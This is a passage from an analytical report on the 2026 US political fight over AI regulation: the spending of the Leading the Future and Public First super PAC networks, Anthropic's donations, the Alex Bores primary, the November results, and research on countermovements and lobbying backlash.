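The Public First network registered its lead super PAC on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded the network to counter Leading the Future and copied its structure. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First, which passes money to the other two. HR NEWS lists the network's aims as transparency rules for companies that build the most advanced models, controls on exports of advanced chips, and opposition to preemption.

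Public First Action's first advertisements, unlike Leading the Future's, were about technology policy. Birnbaum reported that they praised two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Pete Ricketts for supporting export controls. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

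Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic said there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood what was at stake, while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Vlasto and Moffatt had justified their own fund by pointing to "a vast force" on the other side, so both networks said they were responding to a stronger opponent.

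In April, Anthropic told a reporter that it had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Neither organization had mentioned this before, and most news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). This time it stated the limit openly, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the company as saying that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

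Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money can help the nonprofit spend more on elections. It can pay for staff, research and public education, which leaves other donors' money free for elections. It also raises the legal limit on election spending. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election spending must stay below half of its total spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit.

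The early confusion probably helped Public First too. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a fast-growing company made the group look like a credible counterweight, which might attract donors and reassure politicians who feared an attack. A politician considering whether to sponsor a bill would have counted on $20 million of protection that did not exist.

Because of the limit, donors other than Anthropic paid for the advertisements. By a rough count from Transformer's tracker pages *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*, the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September 2026, excluding transfers among them. About $24.3 million of that, or four-fifths, came from Public First Action, which doesn't name its other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money, and other employees gave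 about $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC. The company's limit doesn't apply to personal gifts.

On this measure, funding for the super PACs that want stricter AI rules is harder to trace than funding for the industry's, whose reported money comes almost entirely from four named people. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this complaint in the spring, when at least $5.5 million was untraceable. That amount has more than quadrupled since. Some of the few donors named at that time had links to effective altruism, but the filings don't show whether the large unnamed donors do.

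Public First Action's total is also unclear. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later gave the same total but attributed half of it to Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's July gift to the June total gives $100 million, 40% of it from Anthropic. The organisers told Axios that the surge in donations reflected a backlash against the industry's super PACs. They had an obvious interest in saying so, as the coal coalition did when it raised money by pointing to Al Gore.

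Anthropic's critics think it wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei and the company say their concern about safety is genuine. When Deborah Raji made a similar complaint in 2023, a foundation was paying for the advocacy. Now Anthropic is paying for it directly, so the conflict of interest is plainer, whatever its motives.

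### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, is less connected to AI companies' own money. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it with donations from technology workers, trade unions and parents. It had about $5 million at its disposal and hoped to raise $15 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), but a few weeks later it reported nearly $400,000 in cash (Axios, 2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). It may have spent the difference, or the $5 million may have included pledges, as Leading the Future's total seems to have done.

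Guardrails Alliance campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules, and against billionaires' influence on elections. This broader agenda gives it allies whom Public First might struggle to attract, but also makes it easier for Republicans to dismiss. Like Fairshake, it also threatens to oppose candidates. In October 2026 its sister group, Guardrails Action, wrote to candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The super PAC started a campaign the same day against candidates of both parties backed by AI money (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

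### What each side reported

The table shows the money that the super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission. The July totals come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the October figure comes from HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by the news site The Intercept. Spending totals cover advertisements and other direct campaigning for or against candidates.

| Date | Leading the Future's super PACs | Super PACs that want stricter rules |
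|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $50.8 million raised, $49.6 million in cash | Public First: $50,000 raised |
| End of March 2026 | $75.5 million raised, $51.1 million in cash (main committee only) | Public First: at least $5.5 million from its nonprofit |
| July 2026 | $24.7 million spent, about $31 million in cash | Public First: $20.8 million spent. Guardrails Alliance: nearly $400,000 in cash |
| Autumn 2026 | $34 million in cash (October) | Public First: $29.7 million raised, $1.8 million in cash (end of September) |
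| After the November election | $37.3 million spent (22 November) | Public First: $26.4 million spent (1 December) |

Leading the Future's super PACs raised well over twice as much as Public First's but spent only about 1.4 times as much on candidates. Public First spent nearly everything it had, more than half of it defending Bores. Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars in October, partly because it changed tactics after the primaries, but a group that relies on threats also has reason to keep a large balance for the next election.

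The table leaves out the nonprofits' spending, which includes the $10 million campaign for preemption and probably most of Public First Action's work with conservatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

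The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors on both sides to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters whichever candidates they support. This objection would apply to Anthropic's gifts even if every policy that Public First supports were good.

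## When outside money became the election issue: Oregon 2022 and the 2026 midterms

Election spending can grow so large that voters and reporters start to discuss the money itself. Rivals can then easily argue that a rich outsider is trying to buy the seat. An effective-altruist donor ran into this problem in Oregon in 2022. Four years later, candidates used the argument against the AI industry's super PACs, and those super PACs used it against the groups that Anthropic supports.

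### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Oregon gained a sixth congressional district in 2022, and nine Democrats entered the May primary for the open seat. One of them, Carrick Flynn, had never held office and had worked on AI governance and pandemic preparedness at research institutes close to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wanted more people in Congress who would prepare for the next pandemic. He supplied most of the money for the super PAC Protect Our Future, which spent more than $10 million on Flynn's behalf, a huge sum for one candidate in a House primary.

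The money soon became a main subject of the race. Rivals asked why a crypto billionaire who lived in the Bahamas cared who represented Salem, and critics suspected that he wanted a friendly vote on crypto rules. Then House Majority PAC, the main super PAC of the House Democratic leadership, also spent nearly $1 million supporting Flynn. It normally spends its money on races against Republicans, and Bankman-Fried was one of its large donors in that election. Several of the other candidates jointly condemned the spending, and Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said it was wrong to take sides. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, spent more than $1 million supporting Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Salinas won with about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18%.

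Outside groups spent more than $750 for each of Flynn's roughly 13,000 votes. The advertisements probably gained him more support than resentment of the spending lost him, since an unknown first-time candidate would normally finish well down a field of nine. But they gave his rivals a common cause, and the help from House Majority PAC made the race look like a deal between a donor and the party's leaders. BOLD PAC may also have spent some of its money in response, though it exists to elect Hispanic Democrats and might well have backed Salinas anyway.

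On the same day, Valerie Foushee, a state senator, won her North Carolina primary after Protect Our Future had spent about $1 million supporting her. Foushee already had a local record and other supporters, so hostile voters could not easily describe her as the billionaire's candidate. Voters had little besides the outside money by which to judge Flynn, and he could not legally ask the super PAC to spend less or change its advertisements.

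FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Oregonians had voted in May, before the collapse, so they were reacting to his wealth, his industry and the size of his spending.

### Why Leading the Future chose Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, announced on 17 November 2025 that its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. Bores had a master's degree in computer science, had worked for the data company Palantir, and was the lead sponsor in the state Assembly of the RAISE Act, a bill on the most advanced AI systems. The network's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the United States, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed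 super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025).

The RAISE Act applies only to the largest AI developers. Their main duties, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, are to publish a framework every year explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. New York's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't file its reports or makes false statements in them. The law is aimed at extreme risks, which Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) describes as catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as a virus engineered with an AI system's help.

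Bores and his co-sponsor in the state Senate, Andrew Gounardes, first proposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They cut these to $1 million and $3 million to match California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* still gave the $30 million figure after the signing. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, so an industry that wanted to stop it had little to gain by arguing about it in public.

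Leading the Future therefore attacked Bores over immigration. Its advertisements accused him of having built and sold technology that immigration agents used for deportations, News Ghana reported. Bores said he had left Palantir in 2019 because of that work, and his campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisements false and defamatory. A supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, mocked a super PAC "sponsored by Palantir" for attacking a man over his job at Palantir. That description is loose, since the link is one Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale. But the network did contradict itself when it tried to defeat a critic of the AI industry by telling Manhattan Democrats that he was too close to the industry. The choice of attack shows that it expected those voters to object to such ties.

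The network opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the version that Hochul signed, according to the Associated Press, and by June it was endorsing the law. It still kept attacking Bores and called his views extreme. It may have wanted to punish him for the first draft, or it may have feared what he would propose in Congress, since his own team described the RAISE Act as only a first step. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with his campaign, thought the purpose was to warn other legislators. Her explanation best fits an attack that continued after the policy dispute had mostly ended, but she had an obvious interest in offering it.

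### How much each side spent in New York

Published spending figures for the race range from $21 million to $27 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal election records that the two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Fortune (2026) reported $27 million. An article on the website of Encode AI, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, gives more than $26 million. The figures in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which carries a Bloomberg report, each come to about $23 million.

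| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, just before the vote | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, and $3.5 million pledged | Groups that Anthropic partly funds; the pledge came from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | Public First's network only |
| Stan; NDTV Profit | $8 million to $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First's network only |
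| Encode AI | $8 million | More than $18 million | All super PACs that want strict AI rules, with about $12 million from Public First |
| Fortune | $8 million | $19 million | All super PACs that want strict AI rules |

The counts give similar totals for spending against Bores but different totals for spending in his support. Subtracting $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First's network, close to Encode AI's $12 million. The $15 million figure may include spending that the network doesn't have to report as campaigning for a candidate. NDTV Profit took its national total for Public First from the group itself, and that total is more than twice what the super PACs' filings show. The $18 million and $19 million counts add other groups, presumably including Larsen's. Bores's allies therefore spent 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as his attackers. None of these counts includes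 his own campaign, which raised more than $1 million within a day of its launch in October 2025, a month before Leading the Future named him.

Most of the money for Bores arrived after the attack. Public First, which did not exist when Leading the Future made its announcement, first reported spending $450,000 on him, and its total had passed $10 million by June. From the industry's point of view, this looks like the response function in the contest model, with $8 million of attacks drawing at least $13 million in reply. But Public First would probably have spent some of this money on another candidate if the industry had ignored Bores.

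### Whether the attack helped him

Bores's supporters claimed from the start that the attack had backfired. On the day of the announcement, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said that it strengthened his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Weigel (2025) wrote nine days later that Bores had been far from the front of the field and that becoming the industry's first enemy had given him a boost. Bores told Weigel that he appreciated Leading the Future for "being so direct". His campaign later argued that the group had made an example of him, though not in the way it intended.

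He got national coverage that few state legislators receive, and he finished second. But Weigel was writing seven months before the vote, and the other claims come from the campaign or its friends. Between November and June, voters also saw at least $13 million worth of advertisements supporting him. Those may explain his rise just as well as sympathy does, and nobody can say how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

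Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety, won the June primary with 39% of the vote. He had once worked for Nadler, and neither AI network spent heavily to elect him. Fortune reported that on the night he won, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be taking his cues from either of them. He was treating Public First's support for Bores and Leading the Future's attacks on him as the same kind of interference.

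Leading the Future had encouraged voters to see the race this way. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto described Bores as the candidate whom Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to send to Congress. The charge had some basis, since the super PAC supporting Bores received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Anthropic's own gifts were not supposed to pay for elections, but voters could not tell from the filings whose money it was.

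In both Oregon and New York, then, the winner was a state legislator the biggest spender had not chosen. Two crowded primaries are too few to show that large sums always create an opening for another candidate. Lasher and Salinas also had ordinary advantages, including local allies and years in politics. But Bores had a record too, and he still spent much of his campaign answering questions about outside money.

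Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, thinks the money spent for Bores ruined the industry's plan to frighten other legislators. He has a point, because a legislator considering an AI bill now knows that an attack may bring help. But Bores lost even with roughly twice as much outside money behind him as against him, so a cautious legislator could reasonably conclude that it is better not to be noticed.

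### The results in November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and about 42% of that went to Bores's race. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, according to his analysis, which appeared five days before the vote. The final share was probably a little higher, because 5% would be roughly $3 million and committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on one Republican senator alone.

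Sledge and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed think the industry retreated because voters had come to dislike it. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres, the large computing sites that AI requires. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives Leading the Future's own explanation, which is that the group considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. This is plausible, since few people vote in primaries and the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, but it doesn't fully explain why a group with $34 million in the bank in October spent only about $10 million on the whole general election.

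The safe choices produced a good record on paper. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Both groups had done better in the primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Every Public First candidate except Bores had won.

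Leading the Future's riskier choices in November went badly:

- Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews with 46.5% of the vote. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's committee for supporters of data centres, had paid for the $4.8 million campaign.
- Laurie Buckhout lost a House race in North Carolina. American Mission had spent more than $500,000 on her, and its advertisements had earlier helped her through a crowded primary, according to Fox News.
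- Aaron Flint lost a House race in Montana despite $590,428 from American Mission. Guardrails Alliance had spent money against him.

The network also had successes. It spent more than $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept his seat in a contested race. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written one of the country's broadest state AI laws. It spent more than $1.6 million defending Foushee, whom Bankman-Fried's super PAC had supported in 2022, and she narrowly won her primary against a progressive challenger. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks mostly stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election.

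The winners may not act as their sponsors hope, because advertisements about immigration or jobs don't commit a candidate to anything on AI. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his victory. The group also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

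### Did the money cost votes?

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits voters' opposition to data centres with influencing important races. Many people went further and treated the results as a verdict on the AI industry's spending. Bores told Politico that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centres "can't help you".

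Public opinion on AI was poor. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and the Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Stan reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, while Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The two tallies probably define a measure differently, but both show heavy defeats for data centres.

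The 56% figure is easy to overread because it doesn't measure which way these voters were pushed. Somebody who always votes Democratic and dislikes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor without having changed their vote. The poll also asked about AI and data centres, and a voter can object to a data centre on the edge of town without having heard of Leading the Future. That voter is reacting to the industry's construction plans and would have objected even if the super PACs had spent nothing.

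The national swing alone explains most of the losses. Graham's defeat in South Carolina looks extraordinary because Donald Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Democrats also won nearly every statewide race in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $224 million to support Republicans. Sherrod Brown also took back a Senate seat in Ohio. Republicans supported by Public First lost as well. Stan cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. If voters had punished candidates for taking the industry's side, Republicans who favoured stricter rules should have done noticeably better. In this small sample, party mattered more than who paid for the advertisements.

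Building the Future joined the South Carolina race in the final weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable. A group that backs struggling candidates at the last minute will have a poor record even if its advertisements help them. Leading the Future's 41 winners are as weak a sign of its influence as Fairshake's were in 2024, because most of them had safe seats.

The swing and the anger about AI are hard to separate, though. Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both campaigned against data centres, so the issue was part of how Democrats won. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and a committee formed to support data centres may have made the nickname stick. The money most plausibly did harm by tying a struggling candidate to an unpopular industry just before the vote. Even so, Andrews won by up to seven points, and a few weeks of advertisements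 are unlikely to account for all of that.

The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is harder to attribute to the swing, because he lost in his party's best year for a long time. Guardrails Alliance had campaigned against him and spent $300,000 supporting the winner, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. This is the race that a campaign about AI money is most likely to have decided. But Gomez had nearly lost to another challenger in 2022, well before AI was an election issue, and summaries of TechCrunch's report differ on whether Guardrails spent over $1 million against him alone or against him and Flint together.

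A proper test would compare Republicans Leading the Future supported with similar Republicans it ignored, in districts that voted alike in 2024. The network's preference for safe seats leaves few such pairs. The advertisements may well have had almost no effect in either direction in November, since most of them avoided the subject of AI and spending in the whole AI contest was small beside the $445 million Musk spent on the election.

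### Donors who withdrew, and plans for 2028

The industry's spending more clearly caused problems among its own donors. Greg Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. They gave half. Brockman then withdrew the other $25 million, saying the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, as Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reported.

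The pressure came from his own employees, as Lovely (2026) describes from internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. On 1 June, three weeks before Bores lost, the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft of the public statement that distanced OpenAI from the group, so staff were already uneasy by then. Bloomberg's account puts the "massive pushback" after the New York race. Either way, the campaign against Bores seems to have been central to the quarrel. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, less than the missing gift.

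Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from the group in mid-October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Part of this was probably ordinary caution before an election that Democrats looked likely to win. But Brockman's withdrawal is the strongest case in 2026 of visible spending reducing a campaign's resources, because he gave the reason himself.

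In the spring, the progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, an online tool that shows voters which candidates Leading the Future is supporting, according to Common Dreams. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

Leading the Future intends to spend in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates it backs. Carson expects AI safety to become a litmus test that forces politicians of both parties to be critical of technology companies. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than they fear super PACs.

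Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center disagreed in September, telling Scripps News that the money was "absolutely working" and would bring results in the new Congress. The Senate's rules give his view some support, because AI regulation cannot pass there without 60 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out in response to the results. The industry can therefore keep losing elections like South Carolina's and still stop a federal law, as opponents of the 2009 climate bill did.

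## Did advocacy spending cause the opposition?

Alberta's war room, the coal industry's advertising in 2009 and the AI industry's super PACs all came after donors had paid for advocacy, but that doesn't show that the donors provoked them. Opponents may have been protecting their profits, in which case they would have fought any law that cost them enough, whoever supported it. They may have acted on signs that such a law was close to passing. Or they may have reacted to the donors themselves, alarmed or offended that rich people were paying for the other side.

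Whether a donor's next grant provokes opposition depends on what opponents respond to. If they respond only to the profits at stake, more advocacy provokes no further opposition. If they respond to a bill's chances of passing, advocacy provokes them to the extent that it improves those chances. In the contest model, their response then cancels at most half of what a small increase in advocacy spending would otherwise have achieved, unless the increase prompts them to organise for the first time. If they respond to the money itself, a grant can provoke opposition without helping the bill.

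| What opponents react to | When opposition should grow | Who should join | Effect of a grant that doesn't improve a bill's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to profits | When companies learn what a policy would cost them | Companies with the most to lose | None |
| Signs of success | After a vote, treaty or official report that makes a policy likelier | The same companies, and people who object on principle | None |
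| Visible donor money | After a large gift becomes public | Also people with little at stake in the policy | Opposition grows |

Most opponents probably have more than one of these motives.

### Why countermovements form

Sociologists have mostly explained countermovements as a response to threatened profits and a movement's success. Richard Gale argued in 1986 that they typically represent economic interests that a new movement directly challenges. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg added in 1996 that, besides threatening somebody's interests, the movement must show signs of success and its opponents must have political allies who can help them. Brulle uses their account in his history of the Global Climate Coalition, writing that countermovements begin when a movement starts to influence policy and threaten established interests.

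In this theory, the threat determines who might organise, and signs that the movement is succeeding help determine when they do. The movement's donors matter only because their money may help it succeed.

Organisers also have to persuade people that the threat is real. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of US Senate elections, argues that protest signals that the protesters' side might win. Opposing voters then mobilise if countermovement organisations convince them that a win would threaten their interests.

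What starts a countermovement may differ from what keeps it going. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 gun-control groups with 29 gun-rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. Steadier revenue made the gun-rights groups far less dependent on such moments, and they kept growing for longer. Opposition to climate policy followed a similar pattern. The Global Climate Coalition relied on members' dues and closed when the members lost interest, while think tanks with long-term foundation support continued.

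The political scientist Eric Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, defines policy backlash as mobilisation during or after a policy's enactment that weakens its supporters and makes the policy less likely to last or expand. In *Countermobilization*, a review of Patashnik's 2023 book, SoRelle (2025) explains his argument that a sustained backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. The motive usually comes from a policy whose design leads people to expect a substantial loss. The means are money and organisation. American politics provides plenty of opportunities, because a group that loses in one place can look for sympathetic officials in another.

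Patashnik also coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. The peak was 171 articles in 1964, but 2016, 2017 and 2019 were also among the five highest years. He attributes the growth since the 1970s partly to polarisation between the parties. The count depends on journalists' choice of words. But if he is right, donors who began advocacy in the 2010s would have met more opposition than earlier donors who behaved identically.

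SoRelle doubts that "backlash" is the right word for interest groups that mobilise to avoid losing money, which she regards as ordinary politics. She suggests keeping it for people who fear losing status, such as the North Carolina conservatives who fought legal protections for transgender people that cost them nothing directly. By her definition, the Global Climate Coalition and Leading the Future would not count as backlash, but some of the anger at foreign donors in Alberta might. The distinction helps in guessing people's motives but not in calculating a grant's net return, because a company protecting its revenue can cancel the grant's effect as thoroughly as an offended voter can.

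### Do lobbyists answer each other?

Interest groups spend much of their time lobbying legislators who already agree with them, possibly to cancel out the other side's lobbying. Political scientists call this counteractive lobbying. In *Counteractive Lobbying*, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) tested this explanation on President Reagan's 1987 nomination of Robert Bork to the Supreme Court. Many groups spent heavily on the nomination, and nearly all of them were firmly for or against him. They found that groups lobbied friendly senators mainly to counter opposing groups that were lobbying the same senators. Groups' decisions to lobby unfriendly senators did not depend on what their opponents did.

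This is fairly direct evidence that lobbying provokes more lobbying. But the response was defensive, since groups were protecting votes they thought they already had. All of these groups had also organised before the lobbying the study measured. The study therefore can't show whether one side's spending would create a new opponent, the outcome that would hurt advocates most in the contest model.

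Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain the same puzzle differently. They cite a 1963 study of American trade policy that found lobbyists worked mainly as "service bureaus" for their own supporters. In their theory, lobbyists give allied legislators free research and staff work to help them do more of what they already wanted to do. A group would have reason to do this even if it had no opponents, so heavy lobbying on both sides of a bill does not by itself show that either side is reacting to the other.

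*Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* lists studies that have used the theory of counteractive lobbying to explain why interest groups form and why they lobby federal agencies. One of them, Amy Ando's work on the endangered species list, found no counteractive lobbying.

Lobbying budgets also change for reasons unrelated to opponents. In *Informational Lobbying and Counter-lobbying over Budgets*, Cameron and de Figueiredo tested a model of competing groups on the lobbying expenses of 590 firms and unions in 12 states. As the model predicted, spending varied with which party controlled the legislature and how often the state wrote its budget. So if an industry lobbies more after an election, some of the increase may have happened without any new advocacy.

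### Experiments on public backlash

Warnings about backlash often concern ordinary voters, who may turn against a cause that pushes too fast. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tested this for gay rights in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015). They defined backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

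The researchers recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person one of four news stories. In one story a court legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another the state legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as a comparison. The researchers then asked how warmly people felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. People who had read about gay rights were no more hostile than those who had read about gun control. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), the team's summary for general readers, adds that evangelical Christians and people who favoured social hierarchy showed no backlash either.

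Because a made-up story may be too mild to anger anybody, the researchers repeated the survey with new people in June 2013, just after the Supreme Court had allowed same-sex marriage in California and struck down most of a federal law against it. They found no difference from the answers collected before the rulings.

The second test covered only the days after the rulings, so it would have missed a slow change. Other studies found that support for legal "homosexual relations" fell after earlier court decisions, including the 2003 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage in Massachusetts. But support rose strongly over the long run, so a lasting public backlash seems unlikely.

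The gay-rights movement still met fierce opposition. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain this using Iowa, which journalists had treated as a model of public backlash. The Iowa Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009. In November 2010 voters removed three of its judges, the first to lose a retention vote in the system's 48 years.

Six contributions totalling $990,851 paid for the campaign against the judges, and only about 1% of the money came from inside Iowa. (The study also gives a figure of 18%, which seems to be an average that includes a 2012 race.) If ordinary Iowans had driven the campaign, many of them should have given small sums. The Republican who unseated Iowa's governor in the same election had 13,995 donors, who gave an average of about $630. The campaign against the judges began in August 2010, sixteen months after the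 ruling, when a politician who had just lost a primary for governor took up the cause. Organisers recruited pastors and reminded supporters to turn the ballot over, because the judges were on the back.

The instruction seems to have worked. In 2002, about 405,000 people who voted for governor skipped one of the judges' races, compared with only about 149,000 in 2010. The drop was larger in counties with many evangelical church members and was unrelated to the change in overall turnout. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose from 26.8% to 28.7% around the time of the ruling and reached about 36% by March 2011.

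Bishin and colleagues conclude that leaders who already opposed gay rights had mobilised people who already agreed with them, a theory they expanded in a later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*. They advise activists not to delay for fear of the public. That advice is sound as far as public opinion goes, but it is less reassuring for donors, because the researchers don't count organised resistance as backlash, however much it harms the movement. The judges still lost their jobs, and six contributions were enough to bring that about. The campaign against them existed because of the ruling, so it was backlash in the causal sense that determines a net return.

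No participant in these experiments read that a wealthy donor had paid for the court case. The results suggest that the public doesn't punish a cause for winning, but they leave open whether people would punish it for its funding.

### Climate opposition and the dates of green giving

The Global Climate Coalition formed in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony and the creation of the UN climate panel. *Design to Win*, the foundations' plan for a large increase in climate giving, came out eighteen years later, so the coalition can't have been a reaction to that money. Its arguments also weren't about donors. According to Brulle, it told Congress in 1989 and 1990 that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that developing countries would have to act too.

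The coalition's membership and spending rose and fell with the treaty negotiations. Membership peaked in June 1991, as governments negotiated the treaty they would sign in Rio. Spending rose from about $550,000 in 1994 to more than $2 million in 1997, the year of Kyoto, and was back to about $550,000 by 2001. This is consistent with opponents responding to signs that advocacy is succeeding, and evidently weak signs were enough. When the coalition formed in 1989, no international agreement limited carbon emissions, but the Montreal Protocol had just shown that governments could agree to limit other emissions.

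Some of the ideological opposition was even older. Ranchers and miners in the American West began campaigning against federal control of land in the late 1970s. The movement that grew out of their campaign had about 200 member groups in 1988 and more than 1,500 by 1995. Several of its national organisations later fought the Kyoto Protocol.

Contributions to the conservative groups that Brulle and colleagues studied rose fairly steadily between 2003 and 2018, even though climate philanthropy jumped partway through. That is only weak evidence against a reaction to green donors, because the contributions paid for work on every subject. The estimate for climate and energy work alone peaked in 2012, about four years after foundations began their big increase. That peak could be a delayed reaction to the foundations' money, to the 2009 bill, or to the regulations President Obama turned to after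 the bill failed.

The coal industry's fundraising against Al Gore is the clearest sign in the climate record that opponents were reacting to advocacy spending. Even in that case, the money came from coal companies and their customers, who had the most to lose from a carbon limit.

### AI lobbying and the dates of the grants

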